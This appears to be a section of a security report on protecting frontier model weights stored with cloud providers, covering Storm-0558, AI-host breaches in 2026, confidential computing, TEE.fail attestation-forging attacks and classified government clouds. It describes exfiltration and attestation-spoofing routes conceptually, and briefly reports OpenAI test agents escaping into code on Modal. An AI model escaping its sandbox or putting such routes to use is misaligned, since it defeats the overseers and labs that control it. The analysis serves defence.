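Microsoft began responding before the Board published its report. In July 2023 it dropped the extra charge for detailed logs after criticism from lawmakers, according to CIO Dive, and in November it announced a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative. After the report, it assigned engineers to find and fix outdated systems, CPO Magazine reported.

Microsoft's reforms to its signing keys are the most relevant. Microsoft (2025) reported that it had moved the keys for consumer and business logins into protected hardware, with automatic replacement. It had also moved the service that signs consumer tokens to virtual machines protected by confidential computing, and by November 2025 it had done the same for about 95 per cent of the machines that sign business tokens. Microsoft is therefore protecting its most valuable keys with the type of technology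 that might one day prevent a cloud host from accessing a lab's weights.

Almost two years after the intrusion, Microsoft could not be certain that it had fixed the weakness the attacker used. Charlie Bell, its security chief, said the changes addressed methods "that we suspect the actor used", according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025).

Outsiders find it hard to measure the programme's progress, and all the figures here come from Microsoft. In April 2025, SecurityWeek reported that five of the programme's 28 objectives were near completion and another 11 had made significant progress. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) counted three objectives that had reached their target, three that were nearly there and twelve with significant progress. These counts may not be comparable, because Microsoft revises its objectives over time. Microsoft's *Securing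 our future* (2026) gives more concrete figures, such as that phishing-resistant logins now protect 99.97 per cent of the company's user-device pairs.

There has been little independent assessment of Microsoft's security reforms. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, wrote that he had seen "significant effort" by Microsoft to improve its basic security. Joyce was a member of the Board, but he wrote this within days of its report, before Microsoft had made most of the reforms.

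The Board could not go back and check, because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members in January 2025, saying that it wanted to cut costs. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the dismissals ended the Board's investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked hacking campaign against US telecoms companies, and that the seats were still empty in November 2026. When Microsoft's email service failed worldwide that month, Microsoft wrote the post-mortem itself and attributed the failure to a software defect, not an attack. *Quo iisti CSRB?* (Rosenzweig, 2026) argues that such explanations may well be accurate but that an independent body should examine them.

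The old Board had no power to compel evidence, and it could take up an incident only if the president, the homeland security secretary or the head of CISA assigned it. Two proposals in Congress would create a successor, and the one from Senator Ed Markey would give it subpoena power. Both will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. For now, labs depend largely on Microsoft itself to tell them whether it has fixed its problems.

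### From mailboxes to weights

Stealing weights would be harder than stealing email in some ways. People expect to read their email from anywhere, so a forged token was enough to get in. A lab can keep its weights on machines that accept connections only from a few known places, so a valid login from anywhere else would fail. A frontier model also takes up terabytes, whereas the State Department's 60,000 emails would fit on a memory stick.

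The large size of model weights helps protect them only if someone measures outgoing data. A terabyte sent evenly over six weeks is less than 300 kilobytes a second, slower than a high-definition video stream. Microsoft's systems accepted Storm-0558's tokens as genuine, and a thief using the same method on a lab would look like one of its engineers. A hard cap on outgoing data, like the one RAND requires at SL4, would still limit such a thief because it applies to everyone.

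The two cases are most alike in their dependence on keys that the customer neither holds nor sees. If a lab's engineers sign in through their cloud provider's identity system, someone who can forge tokens for that system can impersonate any of them. If the lab also uses the provider's key-management service, the impostor may be able to decrypt the stored weights. A lab can reduce this risk by running its own sign-in system and keeping its decryption keys elsewhere, but it would still depend on the credentials that the provider's administrators use to manage the machines, which it can't replace.

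A lab might also be less able than the State Department to notice a breach. Every time the intruders opened a mailbox, they left an entry in a log that the department could read. CISA re-enacted the attack and found that the intruders could not have avoided leaving these entries. But someone who copies weights from memory, working underneath the lab's virtual machine, need not touch anything that the lab logs.

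Storm-0558 is also hard to classify under Anthropic's former list of attackers, which covered states that use broad, untargeted techniques but not those that specifically target Anthropic. One stolen key could open almost any customer's mailbox, and the group chose which ones to enter. An attack on a provider can use a broad method to reach chosen victims, so a lab that excludes states that target it can't easily claim to be protected against states that use untargeted techniques.

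### Why so few insider cases are public

Publicly known cases of employees at large cloud providers abusing their access to customers' data are rare. In better-known insider cases, the employee usually steals from the employer. For example, Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, took Google's AI trade secrets. His case shows that people inside a large cloud provider can be tempted to steal such secrets, but it doesn't show that they steal from customers.

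Thefts from an employer are probably much more likely to become public than thefts of a customer's data. A company that loses its own secrets has the access records and a good reason to go to the police. When an employee copies a customer's data, the provider still has the records, but going public would embarrass it. It could quietly dismiss the employee, and the customer may never learn of the theft. The Board asked that customers receive logs of the provider's own access, which would give them a way to find out.

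Public cases might also be rare because such thefts really are rare. Large providers restrict and record what their staff do, as Amazon describes in its framework, and a public scandal could drive away many customers. But most of the record dates from before anyone stored frontier weights on rented machines. Few earlier customers had a single set of files that cost tens of millions of dollars to make and that a thief could use immediately. Even a spotless history would therefore be weak evidence of how employees behave when they could steal something that valuable.

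Customers can sometimes gather evidence of misuse without a provider's help. From July to November 2026, the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to popular AI services, each containing unique web addresses and fake login details, and watched whether anyone used them. BagheeraAltered (2026) reports in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* that strangers did. Dragos reported evidence that intruders had compromised some providers, and that some companies selling AI models through online marketplaces had accessed customers' prompts without authorisation. The second finding matters more here because it concerns the providers themselves rather than intruders.

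The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers stole prompts from three hosting companies. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many hosts, then removed 125 services from its list of services that keep no customer data. Hosts in such a marketplace can be much smaller than Amazon or Google and have far less to lose, so the findings don't apply directly to large cloud providers.

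The method would not work well for weights either. Dragos caught the thieves because they tried out the fake details. A thief can run stolen weights on a private machine, where nothing alerts the lab. A lab could store fake credentials next to its weights and might catch an intruder who takes everything, but not one who copies only the model.

### Break-ins at AI hosts in 2026

Fireworks AI runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that criminals had used its internal credentials to reach secrets that some customers had stored with it. A second attack began on 23 October at the third-party cloud provider that hosted its research and development machines. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, quotes the company as saying that the intruders used the provider to reach those machines and then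 ran their own program on them, which exposed more customer data.

That data included fragments of datasets and unfinished model weights, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), which cites the company's 9 November bulletin. The incident affected a few customers. It is a public example of the route a lab has most reason to fear, in which an outsider breaks into the cloud company and uses that access to reach machines that hold weights.

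The loss was probably far smaller than the theft of a frontier model would be. The weights were unfinished, and since much of Fireworks' business is running openly available models, they may have been customers' adaptations of models that anyone can download. The intruders also seem not to have been after weights. Fireworks linked the attacks to "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal access to AI services and resell it, leaving the victim with the bill. Greig reports that such thefts have cost some companies more than $100,000 in a day. The criminals' lack of interest in weights should not reassure labs much, because a financially motivated gang, not an intelligence agency, was still able to reach them.

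The damage spread to Fireworks' customers through the access and data they had given it:

- Uber traced a theft of driver's licence data to an attacker who used Fireworks' valid credentials, as David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, recounts. Uber's alerts never went off.
- Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had given Fireworks a key that opened a store of records from its coding agents. Passwords and other credentials in those records helped the attackers to plant a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace.
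- Notion, which makes workplace software, lost chat transcripts from fewer than 1 per cent of its customers' workspaces, according to Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*.

In both the Uber breach and Storm-0558's use of forged tokens, the attacker had credentials that the system accepted, so there was little to identify the access as an attack.

An incident at a cloud host can be a customer's fault rather than the host's. When OpenAI's escaped test agents got into code running on the cloud company Modal in July, Modal's technology chief told Fortune (2026) that the security gap was in a customer's code, not in Modal's systems. Fault is harder to assign in other breaches. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists one at Lightning AI, which provides a platform for building AI models, among many from the same few weeks. Stanciuc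 (2026), in *Hackers breached the US Air Force’s Cloud One platform, Reuters reports*, describes a breach of the Air Force's main cloud platform that halted the transfer of systems to it.

The Fireworks case also shows a limit of vetting, because customers could have examined Fireworks carefully and still missed the weak point, a company that Fireworks rented from. The SL5 draft tries to address this by requiring a lab's security terms to bind its suppliers' subcontractors too. A lab that rents directly from a hyperscaler has fewer companies to check, but a lab that lets smaller hosts run its model has to find out whose machines they use.

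## Can hardware keep the provider from reading the weights?

If a rented machine never exposed readable weights, a break-in at the cloud provider would give a thief only encrypted files. Confidential computing comes close to this by decrypting the weights only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Methods for computing on encrypted data would avoid decrypting them at all, but are not yet practical for large models. With current hardware, a lab can keep the provider's ordinary software and most of its staff from reading the weights, but it can't reliably stop someone who can open up the server. If the provider designed the protection itself, the lab also still has to trust the provider as a company.

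### From an encrypted file to a running model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out how a lab could run a model on a provider's machines without sharing the weights with the provider. (Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, is an AI security company.) The design assumes that an attacker may control everything outside the TEE, including the provider's machines, network and storage. The lab has to trust somebody at every step:

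1. The lab encrypts the weights and uploads them. It also needs a program to run inside the TEE, which will load the model and compute its answers. The lab can read the program's source code, but it has to trust whoever compiles it, because a provider that did so could add a function that leaks the weights. The remedy is for each party to compile the same code and check that the results are identical.
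2. The provider starts the program inside a TEE on one of its machines. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program, which changes if anyone alters the code. The lab trusts the hardware to do this correctly.
3. The hardware signs an attestation, a statement that contains the fingerprint and a temporary public key. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only this TEE can read. The lab trusts the company that stands behind the signature, and it trusts that nobody has stolen the signing key.
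4. A key service checks the attestation. If the signature and the fingerprint are right, the service encrypts the key to the weights so that only this TEE can read it, and sends it. The message crosses the provider's network, but the provider can't open it. The lab trusts whoever runs the key service.
5. The TEE decrypts the weights and the accelerator computes with them. The lab now trusts the accelerator's maker too, and the protection of the link between the accelerator and the processor.
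6. The program sends out the model's answers and nothing else. The lab trusts its own audit of the program, since a bug could let an attacker in or the weights out.

The provider drops off this list only if it doesn't compile the program on its own, make the hardware or run the key service.

The design covers only inference, when a finished model answers requests. If the lab trained the model on the same provider's machines without a TEE, the provider could have read the weights before the lab encrypted them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention that the lab can close this gap by hardening its training servers and destroying every readable copy of the weights after encrypting them, or by training inside a TEE as well. An insecure backup would also defeat the design.

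### Who runs the key service?

The most convenient place to keep the key is the provider's own key service, which may already be able to check attestations from the provider's TEEs. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this breaks the promise that the provider can't read the weights. The provider has physical and network access to the service, so it could bypass the rules that reserve the key for the TEE. An intruder who took over the lab's administrator account with the provider could edit those rules.

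Amazon's promise that no employee can get into its key management service addresses the worry about rogue staff well, but the lab would still be relying on Amazon's account of its own system.

A lab can avoid this by running a key service on its own machine elsewhere. It then has to make the service secure, connect it to the provider's data centre over an outside network, and check attestations without mistakes. If the check has a flaw, an attacker could present a malicious program and receive the key. The service also has to refuse old versions of the lab's own program. Otherwise an attacker could start a version with a known bug, let the service send it the key, and use the bug to extract the weights.

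The strictest option is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never exists anywhere else. RAND's SL4 conditions effectively require this. It is awkward because some TEEs have no permanent storage, and a service that keeps its key in memory has to keep running or it loses the key.

### Nitro: the provider vouches for itself

Amazon's Nitro system is the best-documented attempt by a cloud provider to lock out its own staff. It combines Amazon's own hardware cards and security chip with a small hypervisor. Liguori writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that a typical commercial hypervisor gives administrators full access, whereas Nitro has no user with that access. Amazon's staff can maintain a machine only through a fixed set of commands, none of which can access customers' data.

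Amazon commissioned the security firm NCC Group to review these claims, and the review became part of the argument over Anthropic's policy. *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the French edition of the report, affirmed all seven, including that no employee can log in to the underlying machine, that the system logs every use of the administrative commands, and that machines run only software Amazon has tested and signed. The design also has no emergency procedure for bypassing the protections, the "break glass" access that worried RAND.

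The review rests on less evidence than its conclusions suggest. Redford and Kuan interviewed senior Nitro engineers and read Amazon's design documents, but they did no practical testing and did not examine the implementation in depth. The review did not cover the hypervisor's code, the Nitro cards or physical security, and the reviewers could not confirm that Amazon had built the system as designed.

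Even if Amazon built everything as described, the review does not refute Habryka's objection that the company's leaders could order changes. Redford and Kuan concluded that no malicious individual, even with an operator's or a Nitro developer's access, could add unauthorised functions to the system. But Amazon's machines accept the software that Amazon signs, so management could authorise a new version that reads customers' memory. The reviewers expressly gave no assurance about later policy changes, whether voluntary or forced on Amazon.

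They also relied on the argument that letting employees see customers' data would run against Amazon's business interests. This is persuasive for most customers, but weaker for the weights of a lab whose models compete with Amazon's.

Amazon also offers Nitro Enclaves, TEEs that a customer can create within its rented machine to keep secrets from the customer's own administrators. Amazon's system signs the attestation, so a lab that checks it learns only that Amazon vouches for the machine. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), advice to developers from the security firm Trail of Bits, considers attacks on an enclave from the customer's side and has to assume that Amazon's hypervisor isn't malicious.

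Amazon has since produced better evidence that the software does what it should. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small component of the hypervisor that controls all access to customers' memory. Amazon has proved mathematically that this component keeps one customer's data from anyone unauthorised, across every sequence of events that the proofs cover. The proofs so far cover the main operations for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, and they assume that the hardware works correctly. Amazon offers the component on machines with its Graviton5 processors and plans to let outsiders inspect the code and the proofs.

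This would make it much harder for a bug to expose a lab's weights, and outside inspection would fill part of the gap that NCC Group left. But the proofs can't show whether a particular machine is running the proven code, so the lab would still need a statement signed by Amazon.

### Using another company's chips

Cloud providers also rent out machines protected by the chip maker's technology. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, features of their server processors, encrypt the memory of a whole virtual machine with keys that the hypervisor never holds. Nvidia's H100 and later accelerators have a similar mode, which blocks the host from accessing the accelerator's memory and encrypts data travelling between the processor and the accelerator.

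In this arrangement the chip maker signs the attestation, so the provider's managers can't produce a false one just by approving new software. They would need the chip maker's help, a stolen signing key or a flaw in the chip. The lab has to trust Intel or AMD as well as Nvidia, but it no longer has to rely on the provider's account of what the machine is doing. If everything works, this design could keep the provider as a company from reading the weights, which Nitro can't.

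Tom's Hardware reported a flaw in AMD's chips that let a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestations.

If an accelerator has no protected mode, a lab can attach it to a TEE on the processor, but the weights then cross the link between the two unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this approach as "not airtight". Their paper also treats the accelerator as a single device and leaves out the connections between accelerators. A frontier model is usually far too large for one accelerator, so its weights are spread across many, which constantly exchange data. The SL5 draft calls for encrypting this traffic too.

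### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025 researchers broke the protections of Intel's and AMD's server chips with cheap equipment. The best documented of these attacks, TEE.fail, came from a team mostly at Georgia Tech and Purdue University. The attacker needs physical access to the server, and the team also controlled its operating system. An outsider would struggle to get either in a hyperscaler's data centre, but the company that runs it can arrange both.

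Earlier work had put the price of such an attack at about $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, did it for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment that a hobbyist could buy. What they obtained matters more than the price:

- They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that was fully up to date and that Intel's checks rated as trusted. With it they could sign false attestations for any machine.
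- They passed Nvidia's attestation check while running work with no protection at all. They did not break Nvidia's chip. They presented a genuine attestation from an accelerator in a different computer.
- They extracted secret signing keys from a virtual machine protected by AMD's newest processors, which include a feature meant to stop earlier attacks of a similar kind.

The team took keys rather than large amounts of data, so the attack can't copy terabytes of weights out of memory. But a thief could use the stolen keys to sign a false attestation. A key service that relies on the signature would accept it and send the key that decrypts the weights to an unprotected machine, where the operator could read everything. One compromised server can therefore undermine a lab's checks on all the others.

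The two other attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, came slightly earlier and targeted an older generation of Intel's server processors. The TEE.fail researchers developed WireTap, and a separate group developed Battering RAM. According to the WireTap project's own summary, quoted in *Intel SGX seems dead for blockchain applications*, WireTap also yielded attestation keys for SGX, Intel's older type of TEE.

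None of the chip makers' replies offered a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and adds that AMD plans no mitigation. AMD gave a similar answer to researchers from Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham who reported another physical attack on SEV-SNP. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them an update can't correct the underlying weakness in current processors. They expect this type of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

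The replies are consistent with what the chip makers had promised. Server TEEs are designed for data centres and rely on the operator for physical security. Wombatech (2025) blamed exaggerated promises and misconceptions among the companies, big and small, that use the chips. TEE.fail advises that users "must ensure they trust their cloud", which is a problem for a lab that wanted a TEE so that it wouldn't have to trust its cloud provider.

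The processors on sale do not meet RAND's SL4 conditions, which call for a trusted execution environment that resists physical attack, and their makers don't claim that they do.

The drop in the price of an attack from $170,000 to $1,000 matters less for weights than for most data. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group whose definitions Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt, aims to make it uneconomic for a machine's operator to break into a TEE, but frontier weights cost so much to make that an attack would have been worthwhile even at the old price. Guards, cameras and the risk of being caught deter a provider's staff, but the provider controls the guards and cameras.

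### One company in two roles

Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026) state the problem unusually openly in *C8s*. They work for Confidential.ai, which develops C8s, a system for running groups of machines inside TEEs. Securing model weights is one of its intended uses. They distrust several parties, including the cloud provider, its hypervisor, its network and anyone with privileged access, but their trusted parties include the "physical hardware host", the company that houses and cables the machines.

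The C8s paper acknowledges that in a cloud, the company that controls the chips usually also runs the software. C8s trusts Amazon, Google or Microsoft not to tamper with the chips but distrusts the same company when it runs the software. The paper treats physical attacks, including TEE.fail and Battering RAM, as out of scope.

A design that blocks remote access but not physical attacks can still help protect the weights from individual employees of the provider. An engineer with remote control over thousands of machines usually can't enter the server hall, and a technician in the hall usually doesn't have the engineer's passwords. Blocking the engineer removes the easier and quieter route, and leaves guards to stop the technician. The design also helps against an intruder who breaks in over the internet. It doesn't restrain management, which is in charge of both the engineer and the technician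 and could combine their access. A state that compels the company could do the same.

Some defences against physical attacks make the lab rely more on the operator. *Mind the Gap* proposes that the data centre's operator provide a second signature to confirm that the machine is where it should be. Intel has announced a feature with a similar purpose, called Platform Ownership Endorsement. These measures would stop a criminal from passing off a doctored server at home as one of Google's, but they wouldn't help if the doctored server belonged to Google.

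A lab could instead accept attestations only from listed chips, an idea that Chuang and colleagues also discuss. An attacker would then need access to a listed machine, because a key stolen from any other server would be useless. The lab would have to know that the listed machines were in a safe place, and in a rented hall it would normally learn this from the provider. It could check for itself only by guarding the machines, as RAND expects from SL3 upwards. A lab that used its own guards, and TEEs to keep out the provider's administrators, would have a fairly strong defence against all four provider-side attackers, but it would no longer be using an ordinary cloud.

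### Can a lab use the provider's own accelerators?

When a lab rents Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, the company that operates the chips also makes them. Google writes that Private AI Compute, a service that processes users' data with Google's models, uses AMD's TEE on its processors and Google's own hardened platform on its TPUs. Google describes the platform's properties as "comparable to a typical TEE", which may well be true, but the comparison is Google's own. For Trainium, AWSInsider (2024) quotes Amazon as saying that Nitro's protections extend to machines with Amazon's accelerators, and that no employee can access the data customers send to those machines.

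In both cases a lab gets the kind of protection Nitro offers, which should stop most individual employees from reading the weights, but not the company if it decided to. *AI Security Priorities* lists Nitro and Trainium next to Nvidia's and AMD's products as available TEE hardware. All of these may be equally good at keeping out an intruder, but only the Nvidia and AMD chips come from a company other than the cloud provider. The problem is that one company both makes the chips and runs the data center, so a lab could avoid it by putting TPUs in a building run by someone other than Google.

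A large customer can get a hyperscaler to host protected hardware that the hyperscaler did not design. Nvidia announced at Apple's annual developer conference that Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI features for Apple devices, would expand to Google Cloud on Nvidia Blackwell accelerators with confidential computing, even though Google has its own accelerators and the models draw on the technology behind Google's Gemini. Apple may have had reasons other than security for choosing Nvidia, and the aim is to protect users' data rather than the weights.

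### What labs use in 2026

Frontier labs' interest in confidential computing is ahead of their use of it. *AI Security Priorities* reports that OpenAI is working with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, to use it for production inference. The paper describes a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems. The obstacles include managing keys at scale, monitoring a system that hides its contents, and responding to incidents without being able to look inside. If Anthropic's version runs on Nitro and Trainium, it will protect the weights better against Amazon's employees than against Amazon as a company.

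Most of the services already on sale protect customers' data. Cohere's *Security Model* describes an encrypted service that keeps prompts and responses from the infrastructure operator, who could otherwise read anything in the machine's memory. The same chips can also protect the lab's weights, but that is a separate design problem. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a system can protect the data, the model or both. Meeting a customer's demand for privacy therefore doesn't automatically protect the weights.

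Cost is another obstacle, and estimates differ. Google Cloud advertises confidential machines with Nvidia accelerators as having "minimal performance impact", while Jain and colleagues reported a slowdown of 10 to 20 per cent. The figure probably depends on the model, the hardware and the lab's setup, and *AI Security Priorities* calls for systematic benchmarks across all three. Even a 10 per cent slowdown would be expensive for a lab that spends billions of dollars a year on computing.

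*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, forecast with about 70 per cent confidence that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch services of this type by mid-2027. It also predicted that the same protections would cover users' queries and the weights, so anyone stealing the weights would have to break the defences that keep customers' data private. If so, outsiders checking the privacy claims would also be testing the protection of the weights.

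## How do governments trust commercial clouds with classified data?

US intelligence agencies have stored classified data on a cloud run by Amazon since 2014. They trust a small part of the company, which works on isolated networks, employs people the government has vetted and submits to government checks, and they don't rely on hardware to block Amazon's access. This protects against intruders, rogue employees and foreign states better than an ordinary cloud does. An AI lab could copy some of these measures, but it can't grant security clearances or prosecute people as a state can. The measures also don't protect a customer from the US government.

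### From one CIA contract to eight companies

The CIA first asked for bids in mid-2012. According to Nextgov's *Daring Deal* (2014), Microsoft and AT&T complained that the specifications were too narrow, and the agency rewrote them. In early 2013 it chose AWS over IBM and another bidder for a contract worth up to $600 million and lasting up to ten years. IBM protested that the CIA had evaluated its bid improperly, and the Government Accountability Office, which reviews disputes over federal contracts, partly agreed. *Amazon shifted strategy in pursuit of CIA contract* (Greene, 2013) reported in August that Amazon was bidding again while also fighting in federal court. These disputes were about how the CIA ran the competition, not whether a commercial company should hold its secrets.

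Amazon kept its CIA cloud contract. *CIA's Amazon Private Cloud Now Online* (Sverdlik, 2014) reported that the service had opened to all 17 agencies of the intelligence community. Amazon now has two Top Secret regions, which are groups of data centres that it runs as a unit. FedScoop reports that both are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet or to Amazon's public cloud. Amazon also has regions for data classified Secret, the level below, and opened the second of these in the western United States in October 2025. Microsoft has its own Secret and Top Secret clouds.

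The CIA later replaced the Amazon deal with C2E, a contract for several companies. Bloomberg Government's *CIA Awards Secretive Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Computing Deal* put its value above $10 billion and quoted Google as confirming that it was one of the winners. The Defense Department has also widened its choice of suppliers. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the startup Reflection to put their AI on its classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Some of the companies had already signed contracts and others were still settling the details.

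### Levels of approval

A provider needs separate approvals for different kinds of government data. FedRAMP, which began in 2011, is the US government's programme for approving cloud services for unclassified data. Its High level covers data whose loss could have a severe or catastrophic effect. Among other things, a provider has to show how it will screen the staff who work with the data.

The Defense Department adds its own impact levels (IL). IL4 and IL5 cover sensitive unclassified data, including material that directly supports military operations, and IL6 covers Secret data. Breaking Defense describes IL7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. For Top Secret systems, the intelligence agencies use a directive, ICD 503, which sets out how they judge a computer system's risks before allowing it to operate.

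RAND's benchmark for SL4 is FedRAMP High, a standard for unclassified data that the government does not consider enough for Secret files. The benchmark reaches Top Secret only at SL5.

### What each measure protects against

Different government requirements for a classified region guard against different attackers. The ratings in the table are approximate, and the government doesn't sort its rules by attacker.

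| Measure | Intruder | Rogue employee | Provider's management | Foreign state that compels the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network | Strong | Shuts out staff who work only on the public cloud | Weak | Blocks remote access from abroad |
| Cleared citizen staff | Weak | Strong | Some, because staff risk prosecution if they obey | Some, because it has less hold over the staff |
| Accredited buildings | Strong against physical entry | Some | Weak | Weak |
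| Limits on foreign ownership | None | None | Only where the owners are foreign | Strong against pressure through owners |
| Government inspection | Some | Some | Some, if the company discloses enough | Some |

The separate network is the main protection against intruders. Someone with a forged login like the ones Storm-0558 used on Microsoft's email would have no connection through which to use it. An air gap protects less against anything the provider itself brings in. A classified region needs software updates, and engineers outside the cleared group may have written them. Writing a whole cloud twice would be very expensive for Amazon and Microsoft, so a classified region probably shares much of its code with the public one.

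Clearance is the government's main protection against the provider's own staff. AWS promises that cleared US citizens support its Top Secret cloud at all hours. The government investigates people's backgrounds before clearing them, and it can withdraw a clearance on suspicion alone, which also takes away the person's job. Clearance also makes it harder for management to steal data, because a cleared engineer who is ordered to do something improper can report it to a government security office and could go to prison for obeying. In an ordinary data centre, the engineer can usually complain only to the company.

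The buildings must also meet government standards. AWS (2025) says the data centres of its newest Secret region are designed, built, accredited and operated to the intelligence community's requirements. These standards mainly hinder people who try to get in or carry something out.

Limits on foreign ownership apply to the company as a whole. A US company needs a facility clearance to do classified work, and a company under foreign ownership, control or influence can't get one until it adopts safeguards, such as a board that the foreign owner doesn't control. These limits are the only measure in the table that addresses who can give orders to the provider's executives. They make little difference to Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Oracle, which are American companies.

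The US government can trust a commercial cloud more easily than an AI lab can, for two reasons. Amazon's managers have little to gain from the CIA's files because Amazon doesn't compete with the CIA, but they could use a rival lab's model. The government's legal power over the provider also doesn't threaten the government's own data, though it could threaten a lab's weights stored in the same building.

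### Microsoft's digital escorts

Government inspection depends heavily on what the provider discloses. In July 2025, ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department systems for nearly a decade, an important fact that Microsoft had left out of its disclosures.

The systems held data at IL4 and IL5, the highest levels below classified. The department's IT agency, DISA, acknowledged that companies used the arrangement in "select unclassified environments". ProPublica did not report that Microsoft used it in its Secret or Top Secret clouds, so this case is not evidence that foreign engineers worked on those.

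The department allowed only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents to handle this data, but much of Microsoft's workforce is abroad. Officials raised the possibility of hiring Americans to run the federal cloud. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who dealt with them, told ProPublica that the cost would have made the move to the cloud prohibitively expensive. Microsoft instead paid contractors to supply "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who acted for the foreign engineers:

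1. An engineer in China took on a repair request.
2. An escort in the United States joined the engineer in an online meeting.
3. The engineer sent the escort the commands that would make the repair.
4. The escort pasted them into the government's system.

One contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these exchanges with China-based staff each month. The contractor's job advertisement offered pay from $18 an hour and required a Secret clearance, but listed technical skills only as desirable. An escort told ProPublica that the team could not tell whether the commands were malicious. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, agreed that an escort would not notice if a program labelled as a server repair did something else, but thought such a program could do only limited damage.

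Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that it relied on internal reviews of requests and automated checks of code. A former Microsoft vice president pointed to audit logs as a further safeguard. These safeguards would help, and nobody has publicly shown that an engineer misused the arrangement. But an engineer who can't see the data could still steal it by writing commands that nobody else understands and using them to install a program that copies the data later. The same method would work on a machine that held model weights.

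The escorts met the citizenship rule on paper because an American was at the keyboard. Government guidance for repairs in restricted offices had been stricter, requiring escorts to be technically qualified as well as cleared. A clearance is evidence that an escort is loyal, but it doesn't show whether the escort can read code.

### Why the government didn't notice

Microsoft received FedRAMP approval to handle highly sensitive data in June 2016, around the time it began using escorts. The company says it described the arrangement to the government. However, ProPublica obtained the security plan that Microsoft submitted to the Defense Department in 2025 and found no mention of foreign engineers or of the company's operations in China. ProPublica later reported that the plan did refer to "escorted access". An official reading that phrase could easily have assumed that the person being escorted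 was another American without a clearance.

Other checks missed it too. A former contractor complained to the Defense Department in 2024, and DISA's inspector general referred the matter to management and closed the case. The Cyber Safety Review Board's report on the Storm-0558 intrusion did not mention escorts. Two former members, including John Sherman, who had been the department's chief information officer, told ProPublica they did not remember the Board discussing escorts.

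The Defense Department was a huge customer with its own security rules, outside auditors and the power to end valuable contracts, yet its senior officials learned from the press who was maintaining its systems. A lab that relies on a provider's documents has no obvious reason to expect to be better informed.

### What changed afterwards

Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for Defense Department clouds within days. In August 2025, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a formal letter of concern, an investigation of the engineers' work and a new outside audit, according to ProPublica. The letter was milder than a notice that could have led to the end of Microsoft's contracts. The department has since declined to say whether the investigation found anything.

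In September the department rewrote its cloud rules. ProPublica reports that providers may no longer use staff from adversarial countries, and that escorts must be qualified in the technology they supervise. Providers must also log who the escort and the engineer were, the engineer's country of origin, and every command and settings change.

Congress put the ban into law in December 2025. ProPublica reports that the law covers direct and indirect access by people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and requires the department to brief Congress by June 2026 and then annually for three years. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* describes the ban as applying to citizens of a country of concern, while ProPublica also refers to people based in those countries. The difference would matter for a Chinese citizen working in Seattle, for example.

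Neither change ended escorting, so engineers in other countries can still work on the department's unclassified systems under supervision, although Hegseth had said that no foreign engineer should ever do so. The new law also applies only to the Pentagon's clouds. Microsoft had used China-based staff on systems at the departments of Justice, Treasury and Commerce too, and ProPublica reports that Microsoft confirmed a similar escort arrangement in its cloud for civilian agencies.

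### Frontier models on classified networks

Labs have already placed some of their weights under the government's system, and the dates show how quickly this happened:

- **May 2024.** Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 in its air-gapped Top Secret cloud, as DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024) reported. Officials could not use it until the government had accredited it.
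- **November 2024.** Anthropic's Claude became available at IL6 through Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) reported that Amazon hosted the system.
- **Early 2025.** The government authorised Microsoft's OpenAI service for its Top Secret cloud in January and for Secret data at IL6 in February, according to Microsoft (2025).
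- **August 2025.** Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year.
- **February 2026.** OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon for classified use.
- **September 2026.** Users of Maven, the military's Palantir system, were working with versions of ChatGPT and Grok in place of Claude.

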